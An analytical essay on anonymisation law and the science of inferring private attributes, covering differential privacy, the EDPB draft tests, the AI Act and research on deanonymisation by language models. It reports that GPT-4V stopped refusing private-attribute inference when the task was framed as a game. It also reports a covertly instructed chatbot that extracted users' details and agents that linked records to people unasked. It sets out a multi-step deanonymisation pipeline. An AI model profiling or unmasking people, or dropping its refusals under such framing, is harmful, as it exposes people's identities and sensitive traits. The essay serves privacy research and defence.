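Dalenius's criterion compares what an attacker knows before and after a release, whereas Dwork's differential privacy compares releases made with and without one person's record. The average height of Lithuanian women hardly depends on any one woman, so a noisy version of it satisfies differential privacy, yet an outsider who knows how Gross's height compares with that average still learns her height. In a more practical example that Dwork and Aaron Roth gave later, a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises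 a smoker's premium. The study harms the smoker, but the premium would have risen by the same amount if the smoker had not taken part.

Differential privacy allows such inferences by design, because a definition that forbade them would forbid the study. Suppose a recogniser trained without a patient's record raises an attacker's estimate of her chance of illness from 10% to 31%. If the hospital instead trains it with her record and ε = 0.1, the attacker's odds can change by a factor of at most e^0.2, which keeps the estimate between about 27% and 35%. Differential privacy does not limit the rise from 10% to 31%, which is the reason for building the recogniser.

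### The European draft on anonymisation

European regulators face a similar choice because the GDPR covers only information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EDPB had not published a final version of its draft guidelines by early December 2026.

The draft builds on several judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Nowak* (2017), about a candidate who wanted to see his marked examination script, the Court held that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Under *Breyer* (2016), a visitor's IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of obtaining the visitor's name from someone else. *Scania* (2023) extended similar reasoning to vehicle identification numbers. In *OC v Commission* (2024), as the EDPB recounts, the Court judged a press release by what investigative journalists could find out from it, because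 such releases go to journalists.

The judgment that most influenced the draft is *EDPS v SRB* of September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which winds up failing European banks, had sent shareholders' comments to the accounting firm Deloitte under code numbers (PPC Land, *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*, 2026). The Court accepted that such data may be personal for the sender but anonymous for a recipient who cannot trace the people. When collecting the data, the sender must still tell people who will receive it. The European Commission has proposed writing a version of this rule into the GDPR itself. According to Roussanov, Vibbert and Vermosen (2026), in *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, the Council of member states reportedly dropped the change from its text, and in July 2026 it was unclear whether the change would be adopted.

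The draft defines its three tests as follows:

- **No Record Isolation.** The data contains no combination of values that belongs to one person only.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person in another dataset, as Inside Privacy (2026) summarises it.
- **No Inference.** Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data.

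The wording of the last test determines how the law treats predictions from other people's data. An inference is specific if it is about one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it relies on the data under test, could not come from general knowledge or data about the population at large, and is liable to affect the person's rights and interests. The EDPB gives the example of the statement "Green is a popular colour". Somebody may conclude from it that Connor likes green, which is information about Connor, but the statement remains anonymous because the conclusion comes from the population. In another example, old loan records can still pass the test when a bank finds in them that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and applies this to a new applicant who was never in the records.

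To check whether an inference relies on a person's record, the anonymiser should ideally trace how somebody would draw it. If a model is too opaque for that, the anonymiser can produce the release with and without the person's record and see whether the same inference follows from both. If the original data no longer exists, the anonymiser can argue that the inference could have come from general knowledge. The draft legal test therefore includes Dwork's comparison, but the Board applies it to one dataset and one inference at a time, while differential privacy requires it for every possible dataset and output and sets a numerical limit on the difference.

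PPC Land interprets the test more strictly, warning advertisers that an inference about someone who was never in the file can fail it. The comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because such a person has no record to remove.

### k-anonymity under the three tests

*Anonymisation After SRB* notes that the draft gives no direct guidance on when to use k-anonymity or differential privacy. The clinic's nine-row release gives an idea of how a k-anonymous table would fare.

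| Test | The clinic's 2-anonymous release |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Seven of the nine rows fail |
| No Linkage | Passes for age, postcode and sex if a one-in-two chance is not a "high likelihood"; may fail if another dataset also lists diagnoses |
| No Inference | Fails for the 57-year-old man |

The isolation result comes from the Board's definition of a record, which includes every value known to relate to the same person. k-anonymity compares only the quasi-identifiers. The three women in their thirties match on those, but only one has asthma, so her full row is unique. The only two identical rows belong to the men with hypertension. These rows pass the isolation test because the men share a diagnosis, which also lets the neighbour learn that diagnosis.

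When a record fails the isolation test, the Board asks whether anyone could use it to single out a person. The group helps here, because a stranger who finds the only record listing asthma cannot tell which of three women it belongs to. PPC Land describes a similar example from the draft, a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing in them identifies a respondent, so the survey can count as anonymous.

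Without the record of the man of 57, the other man in his fifties would have no match, and the clinic would have to delete that man's row to keep k = 2. The neighbour would then find nothing about men of that age in the area. The inference therefore relies on the 57-year-old's own record, and the release fails the comparison.

Suppose a health authority publishes the same fields for a whole region, and 900 of the 1,000 men in the group have hypertension. The neighbour puts the man's chance at 90%. Without his record, the table would show 899 of 999, which is still about 90%. The inference passes the test because it comes from the population. The larger k has changed the inference's legal status, but the neighbour is no less sure.

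The EDPB's warning about counts of diagnoses is hard to reconcile with this because it includes no exception for large groups. In a group of 1,000 men who all have hypertension, knowing that a man is included turns near certainty about his diagnosis into certainty. The final version should specify whether that increase counts as meaningful.

Whether a release is anonymous can also depend on who receives it. An anonymiser may take a simplified approach, which ignores differences between recipients, or a contextual one, which considers what each can realistically do. In the Board's worked case, a research institute holds a table of patients. Anyone who knows that a patient is included, and knows the patient's sex, year of birth and postcode, could use the table to learn about that patient. The institute considers who might obtain the table, including its staff and hackers, and concludes that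 patients' friends and relatives are very unlikely to do so. By that reasoning, a clinic's table could be anonymous when held by a distant laboratory but personal data when held by the neighbour.

### The person's own altered picture

The loan records and the hospital's recogniser reveal patterns about other people. A disguised photograph is different because it is derived from the person it shows. For example, a hospital might publish disguised portraits for teaching, and a recogniser trained elsewhere might find in one of them the signs of acromegaly, a rare hormonal disorder that enlarges the jaw and brow.

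There is a good case that the portrait fails No Inference. The Board's glossary counts photographs of a face as a record, and its legal analysis treats a picture as information about the person it shows. If the hospital removed her photograph and produced the release again, there would be no portrait of her to diagnose, and general knowledge would supply only the base rate of a few cases in 100,000 people. The pattern that links a heavy jaw to the disorder comes from other patients, but diagnosing her requires applying it to her face.

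The opposing argument is that an inference must be specific as well as meaningful, so it must concern an identified or identifiable person. If the disguise works, nobody can connect the diagnosis in the picture to a person. The Board itself accepts that researchers often want to learn something about people without being able to tell who they are. On this view, a teaching portrait that shows age, sex and illness can be anonymous, just as a medical textbook can describe a case without identifying the patient.

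The second argument seems to fit the draft better, but it makes the answer depend entirely on how well the portrait is disguised. Anyone who can link the portrait to the patient also learns her diagnosis, and the first argument then applies in full. Hanisch and colleagues' retrained recogniser identified more than 60% of blurred faces, so few disguises can be presumed to work. k-Same on a closed set does better, but a group of only acromegaly patients would still reveal every member's diagnosis.

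The Board defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context so that they can be treated differently, which does not require a name. Its example is live camera footage of a street where only one person is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog. A disguise that changes that person's face but not the suit or the dog would do little to prevent identification. The Board also does not require an attacker to be certain, only confident enough to treat the person differently, and an insurer might act on 31% confidence.

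Chhabra and colleagues' attribute-suppression method is designed to keep an altered picture linkable to the person it shows, and so to fail No Linkage. The picture is therefore personal data for anyone who has face-matching software and a set of named photographs, even if the attribute is hidden. The GDPR then applies to the picture and to anything the holder infers from it.

### Harm that breaks no release criterion

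A bank's old loan records may be anonymous, but its conclusion about a new applicant is personal data because it concerns a particular person. The law thus regulates how the bank applies a pattern learned from those records, but not the pattern itself. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that this regulation is too weak. People have rights to see, correct and erase the data they provided, but much less control over what a company concludes from it. In 2014, for example, the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an official's file on a residence application was not the applicant's personal data. In *Nowak*, it held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but did not let the candidate use data protection law to contest the marking.

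"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a new right covering high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage reputation, or that are hard to verify but used for important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge it. The right would apply whether or not a release was anonymous, and whatever the size of its groups. A woman whom a recogniser wrongly flagged as ill could challenge the inference even if her own data had never been released.

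Defenders of differential privacy usually reply that a medical finding about smokers does not belong to any individual smoker. Frank McSherry, another of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes between a person's own secrets and secrets about that person. Differential privacy protects what only the person's own data could reveal. On this view, people have no right to withhold what can be inferred from everyone else's data, and such a right would let one patient block research on all the others. Defenders would address an insurer's or employer's misuse of a prediction with a law against the misuse, such as discrimination law.

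The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Wachter and Mittelstadt's right applies to whoever uses the pattern on a particular person and does not suppress the pattern itself. Accurate predictions are a harder problem for them. A reliability requirement would stop an insurer that relies on a flag with a 31% chance of being right, but not one that has combined three independent clues to reach 88%. Stopping that insurer would depend on their other two conditions, that the data and the purpose are acceptable. Those are moral judgements, and a company and the person it has profiled will often disagree about them. Discrimination law also has a gap, because it generally applies after somebody has suffered a disadvantage, and a man whose family learns of his sexual orientation from software may have no employer or insurer to sue.

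### Legal limits on recognisers

European law has begun to restrict some of these predictions directly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about published declarations of officials' interests, the Court of Justice held that naming an official's partner amounts to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can infer it. The GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data can therefore apply to facts that reveal a sensitive attribute only through inference.

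The EU's AI Act goes further for a few attributes. It bans systems that categorise individuals by biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political, religious or philosophical convictions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as revised in July 2026. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and penalties followed on 2 August 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a social media platform that, like Wang and Kosinski's classifier, estimates sexual orientation from photographs, in this case to show users personalised advertisements.

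Sex, age and health are not on the list, so the ban would not cover the hospital's recogniser or any of the sex classifiers that researchers have tried to defeat. It also does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which would probably include Wang and Kosinski's. It places no duties on private people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as a neighbour who runs a photograph through a recogniser out of curiosity.

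The ban is also limited to biometric data, so a company may lawfully predict religion from purchases or postcodes, subject to the GDPR, even though the same prediction from a face is illegal. The Act defines biometric data as a kind of personal data, so the ban can apply to a classifier that predicts race from a disguised portrait if someone can connect the portrait to its subject. If the portrait really is anonymous, the classifier appears to be outside the ban.

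For sensitive or protected attributes not on the list, the Act classes systems that infer them from biometric data as high-risk and sets requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. The July revision postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. It did not delay the duty of organisations that use biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it. Enforcement has only started. Denmark's digital agency reported in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first checks for prohibited practices in September 2026, with telemarketing among the industries it looked at.

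## Inferring attributes from ordinary text and photos

Wang and Kosinski's classifier needed thousands of labelled photographs to learn a single attribute. A large language model is a general model trained on vast amounts of text, and it can answer written questions without such preparation. Anyone can paste a stranger's forum posts into one and ask for the writer's age, location and occupation. Vision-language models can answer the same questions from photographs.

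### Quasi-identifiers that nobody listed

The Netflix ratings showed that a data holder cannot always identify the quasi-identifiers beforehand, even when each film is a column that the holder can see. A forum post has no such columns, and any phrase in it, or any object in the background of a photo, may reveal an age, a place or an occupation. Each value that an attacker infers then works as a quasi-identifier that the holder never listed.

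Here is an invented post from late 2026: "Handover on the ward ran late again, so I missed the last 14 and walked home by the canal. I was in my final year at school when the euro coins came in, and my knees know it." It doesn't state the writer's city, job or age, but a model could infer all three. The example assumes that the writer lives in a country of 17 million people, and the shares in the table are also invented.

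| Inferred attribute | Clue | Share of the people in the row above | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a certain city | A line 14 and a canal | 500,000 of 17 million | 500,000 |
| Hospital nurse | Handover on a ward | 1% | 5,000 |
| Aged 42 to 44 | Final school year in 2002 | 6% | 300 |

Three inferences reduce the number of possible authors from 17 million to 300. If 2% of these nurses have twins, a later post that mentions having twins leaves six people, and a colleague could probably tell which of them wrote it. Each share has to be conditional on the earlier inferences. The last row, for example, should use the share of the city's hospital nurses who are 42 to 44, because nurses may be older or younger than other residents.

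Being one of 300 people who match a writer's inferred attributes protects the writer less than being in a group of 300 in a k-anonymous table. People in the table's group may have different diagnoses, but the people who match the inferred attributes all share them. An advertiser who wants to know the writer's job, age and city therefore has them without needing a name.

### Reddit posts and photos without faces

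Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test in *Beyond Memorization*, using 5,814 comments by 520 users of the discussion site Reddit. They labelled eight attributes by hand, including age, sex, income, occupation and place of residence, then gave the comments to nine language models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4, matched the label with its first guess in 85.5% of cases and with one of its first three guesses in 95.2%. Its accuracy was 98% for sex, 86% for residence and 63% for income. The researchers estimate that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

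"Beyond Memorization" (Staab et al., 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

The accuracy figure measures agreement with careful human readers, because the labels were the researchers' own inferences. Those readers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. The figure covers only the 1,066 labels they were fairly certain of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people and eight attributes. The test did not show how often the model would have guessed the rest wrongly. Combining attributes makes a mistake more likely. If each inference is right 85.5% of the time and the errors are independent, all three inferences about the nurse are right only 62.5% of the time, and otherwise the attacker searches the wrong group of people.

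Deleting the obvious clues only partly prevented such inferences. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that removes places, people, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy in inferring residence fell from 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the attributes that human readers had found easiest to infer, but by only 8 for the hardest, because the clues to those were in dialect, habits and context.

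An attacker who talks to the target can also draw out new clues. Staab and colleagues simulated this with a chatbot secretly instructed to find out where users lived and their age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot still inferred 59% of the attributes correctly.

In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with pictures that Reddit users had posted, mostly of rooms and belongings. They labelled each picture without looking at anything else, then dropped any label that the poster's comments contradicted. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, inferred 77.6% of the 554 labels correctly. Its accuracy was still 76.4% on pictures where no part of a person was visible, so disguising faces would not have protected the people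 who posted them.

In one picture, the model inferred that the location was Wisconsin from a football team's logo on the wall of a student's room. In another, a sheet of paper in a kitchen was too small to read until the model marked the area and a program enlarged it, revealing a Colorado tax form. Enlarging parts of pictures in this way raised the model's accuracy at inferring a person's city or state from 58% to 65%.

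GPT-4V refused 54.5% of requests to infer private attributes when Tömekçe and colleagues asked plainly, but only 1.2% when they presented the task as a game. Processing the whole set cost $12 and took five minutes, compared with about $1,400 and 40 hours for human labelling. Models that did better on a general test of visual reasoning also inferred more private attributes, so the researchers expected the risk to grow with each generation of models.

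### Results from 2025 and 2026

*MultiPriv*, a 2025 benchmark, tests more than 50 vision-language models on 36 private attributes. According to the paper, most of the risk comes from reasoning, which lets a model link clues across several pictures, and less comes from how well the model sees any one of them.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested attribute inference on 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments. It took their age and sex from the tags that users attach to their own names, which are more accurate than a reader's guess. Its program turns each user's history into a network of facts linked to the posts they came from, which shows where the leak is, and then queries the network. The program was right 84.6% of the time. A plain prompt containing the user's whole history did better, at about 92%, but failed for seven users whose histories were too long. Both methods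 used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results probably understate what an attacker could do now.

The program cited a median of about 3% of a user's posts as evidence, or roughly a dozen posts for someone with 450. Given only those posts, the model inferred the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. Users might therefore protect their privacy considerably by deleting or rewriting a few posts. Khan and colleagues caution that the cited posts are not a complete list, because others may contain the same fact.

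Location has become the best-studied attribute inferred from photos. Older methods for location privacy, including a form of k-anonymity, blur the coordinates that a phone reports but do not alter the picture. For *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that named the place. Some came from DoxBench, a set of 500 everyday pictures taken in California. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) introduced DoxBench to test reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

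Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the 525 photographs within one kilometre of the correct location and 58.5% within 25 kilometres. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini placed 17.0% and 48.4% within those distances. Both are small, cheap models, and locating each photograph cost less than 20 cents. Climate, terrain and vegetation mostly narrowed the search to a region, and small local details then identified the spot. To obscure the location, a data holder would have to find those details in every photograph.

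### From a profile to a person

An attacker who has inferred enough attributes can look for the person they describe. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated this for ordinary writing in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads someone's posts and summarises the traits that might identify them, such as city, profession, hobbies and opinions.
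2. **Search.** Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists. A program then picks the 15 or 100 candidates closest to the target.
3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and chooses the best match. In two of the three tests, a further model then checked the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker ranks the matches by confidence, either from the model's own scores or from a tournament in which a model repeatedly judges which of two matches is more plausible. Below a chosen threshold the attacker names nobody.

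The threshold sets a tradeoff between precision, the share of named matches that are correct, and recall, the share of findable people whom the attacker names correctly. At 90% precision, one in ten named matches is wrong.

Lermen and colleagues built three datasets with known answers. For the first, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then tried to match the accounts to the profiles. For the second, they split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between the main film forum and five smaller ones. For the third, they divided Reddit histories into an earlier and a later part, a year apart. For comparison, they adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's method for attacking the Netflix data, a method that needs structured records.

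| Test | Targets | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Adapted Netflix attack at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | 89,000 | 55% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit, a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

With only 1,000 Hacker News candidates, recall at 90% precision rose to 68%, while the best method without a language model stayed near zero throughout. The reasoning step accounted for much of that recall. On the full Hacker News set, search alone reached 26%.

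The film test was hardest because the attacker saw only opinions about films, and for nearly half the users only one film appeared on both sides. Recall was 3% for those users and 48% for users with ten or more films in common. Each additional fact reduces the number of people who fit the description, as it did for the nurse.

Lermen and colleagues also had an agent, a model that searches the web by itself, look for people's real names. Given cleaned profiles of 338 Hacker News users, it named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly and gave no name for the rest, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. Their only test on people whose identity somebody had actually tried to hide used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed past research, the agent identified nine, as far as the researchers could judge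 by hand.

The other tests used stand-ins for people who want to stay hidden. Users who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are probably less careful than such people, and two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues accept that the measured recall may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of false matches should carry over to real cases. They cannot rule out that the models had seen some of the posts in training, although results improved when the models reasoned for longer, which memory alone would not explain.

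The main tests also guaranteed that every target had a match among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues calculate what happens when most targets have none, and report at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one in 10,000 has a match. That figure is weaker than it looks. Let π be the share of targets with a match, R the recall, W the rate of wrong matches among them, and F the rate at which the attacker names somebody for a target who has no match. Then

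precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F).

With π = 0.0001 and R = 0.09, 90% precision requires F to be no more than about one in a million. The test had only 5,000 targets without a match, too few to measure so small a rate. The estimate of 35% to 45% recall among a million candidates also comes from extending a straight line well beyond the data, as the paper acknowledges.

Two other studies from 2026 support the general finding. In one, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues returned to the Netflix data and gave agents the version of the task with the fewest clues. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching program. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to people without being asked to identify anyone.

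Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied services that forward a user's questions to a chatbot without the user's name. An attacker with the user's earlier conversations could recognise at least one anonymous conversation for about 50–75% of users in the SWE-Chat collection and up to about 10% in WildChat. Defences that alter the text did not prevent this. The attacker wrongly accepted 10% of outsiders, so a match on its own would be weak evidence.

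Lermen and colleagues conclude that k-anonymity and differential privacy do not account for such attacks because they were designed for structured databases. This is a fair criticism of k-anonymity, but differential privacy's guarantee does hold against these attacks. It is hard to apply to a forum, though, because readers want the posts themselves, and a procedure that hid the influence of any one writer would leave no posts to read.

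### Counting the people who match a post

A crowd size can still be useful as a warning to the writer. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, developed a method called BRANCH that estimates how many people in the world match a post. The estimate is

k = n · p,

where n is a population and p the probability that a member of it has all the attributes in the post. This k counts people in the outside world, as Sweeney's k-map does, and not records in a release.

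BRANCH automates the calculation in the nurse's table. A language model puts the attributes in an order that makes the statistics easy to find and identifies which attributes depend on others. It turns each attribute into a question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are women, and answers from its general knowledge. A program then multiplies the answers. For a writer who is autistic and has social anxiety, a model that reasoned without this structure used the general 10% rate for social anxiety instead of the roughly 50% rate among autistic people.

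Zheng and colleagues compared BRANCH's estimates with values that annotators had worked out for Reddit posts and chatbot conversations, using public statistics. With OpenAI's o3-mini, 72.6% of the estimates were within a factor of five of the annotators' value, compared with 59.1% when the same model reasoned step by step without BRANCH. This is a wide margin, since any estimate from 60 to 1,500 counts as correct for a true crowd of 300. Overestimates do the most harm because they reassure people who are at risk. BRANCH seriously overestimated the number for about 12% of the texts, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning once gave 2.5 million when the right answer was 1.

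Estimates that vary a lot between repeated runs are less reliable. With GPT-4o, 86% of the estimates that varied little were within the margin, compared with 49% of those that varied a lot.

Zheng and colleagues explain that k = 1 means that an acquaintance who knows the circumstances could recognise the writer, not that any stranger could. In their main tests, human annotators supplied the list of attributes, so the results do not reflect the risk that the software overlooks a clue. If nobody notices that "the last 14" points to one city, for example, the estimated number of people who match the nurse is 34 times too large.

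Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, ran into a related problem when they used an estimated k as a goal for software. In their system, a small model on the user's own computer rewrites a question before a stronger remote model sees it. They adjusted the small model's instructions to improve both the final answers and the size of the crowd, which they scored as

log₂(k) / log₂(400 million).

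The crowd score runs from 0 to 100, with a crowd of 1,000 scoring 35 and a crowd of 100,000 scoring 58. Five of the six small models already averaged above 93 before the adjustment, and the average hardly rose for any of them afterwards. One possible reason is that the estimator falls back on a population of 400 million when it finds nothing to estimate, so a clue it cannot interpret gets a perfect score for anonymity. For one model, the share of personal details that reached the remote model rose from 35% to 67%, while its crowd score fell only from 94 to 89. The researchers also warn that nobody has calibrated the estimates against real population figures.

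### Rewriting until the model fails

Another approach tests directly whether an attacker can still infer the attribute, without requiring a group of similar people. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses two language models. One tries to infer the writer's attributes from a text and explains its reasoning. The other rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the first model tries again on the new version. In the nurse's text, the first round of rewriting might replace "the last 14" with "my tram", and the second might remove the ward.

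In a test on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker, it inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original texts and 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial tool had masked them. After three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 it was right 45.3% of the time, and after five rounds 41.6%. Five rounds of rewriting without the attacker's explanations protected the texts less than two rounds with them.

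Rewriting loses some of the meaning. Fifty people rated samples of the results, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The score for preserved meaning was 0.79 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. The commercial tool, which replaces words with asterisks, scored 0.47, and people found its output much harder to read.

Some attributes could still be inferred after anonymization because no particular phrase revealed them. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the writer's city in only 1.3% of cases but the country in 46%. It sometimes guessed a writer's sex correctly from a post's topic alone, such as shades of lipstick. That guess relies on a pattern in other people's posts, and the writer can prevent it only by writing about something else.

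The protection depends on the ability of the model that plays the attacker. Larger models in the same family rewrote texts better than smaller ones because they detected more clues. Staab and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee against a more capable attacker or one with background knowledge. A post rewritten to resist GPT-4 in 2024 may still be online when much stronger models can read it. Writers who do not want to send the original to a company must run a model on their own hardware, while an attacker can use the best one available. This disadvantage may be small, since the open model Llama 3.1 70B rewrote texts almost as well as GPT-4.

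Shi and colleagues apply a similar idea to photographs, but their program, GeoShift, replaces clues instead of removing them. It keeps the scene's climate, terrain and general look, chooses a distant place that resembles it, and edits a few small details to suggest the photo was taken there. After the edits, Gemini 3 Flash located 3.8% of photos to within a kilometre, down from 25.7%, and GPT-5 mini located 2.5%, down from 17.0%. Attackers did somewhat better when they asked for several possible locations or discarded clues that contradicted the others, but the edits still prevented most precise matches.

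The edited pictures stay close to the originals but contain false details, which may matter to anyone who relies on them as a record. The attacker in these tests saw one picture at a time, with no caption, account name or earlier posts. An unedited photograph of the same street on the same account could reveal the true location.
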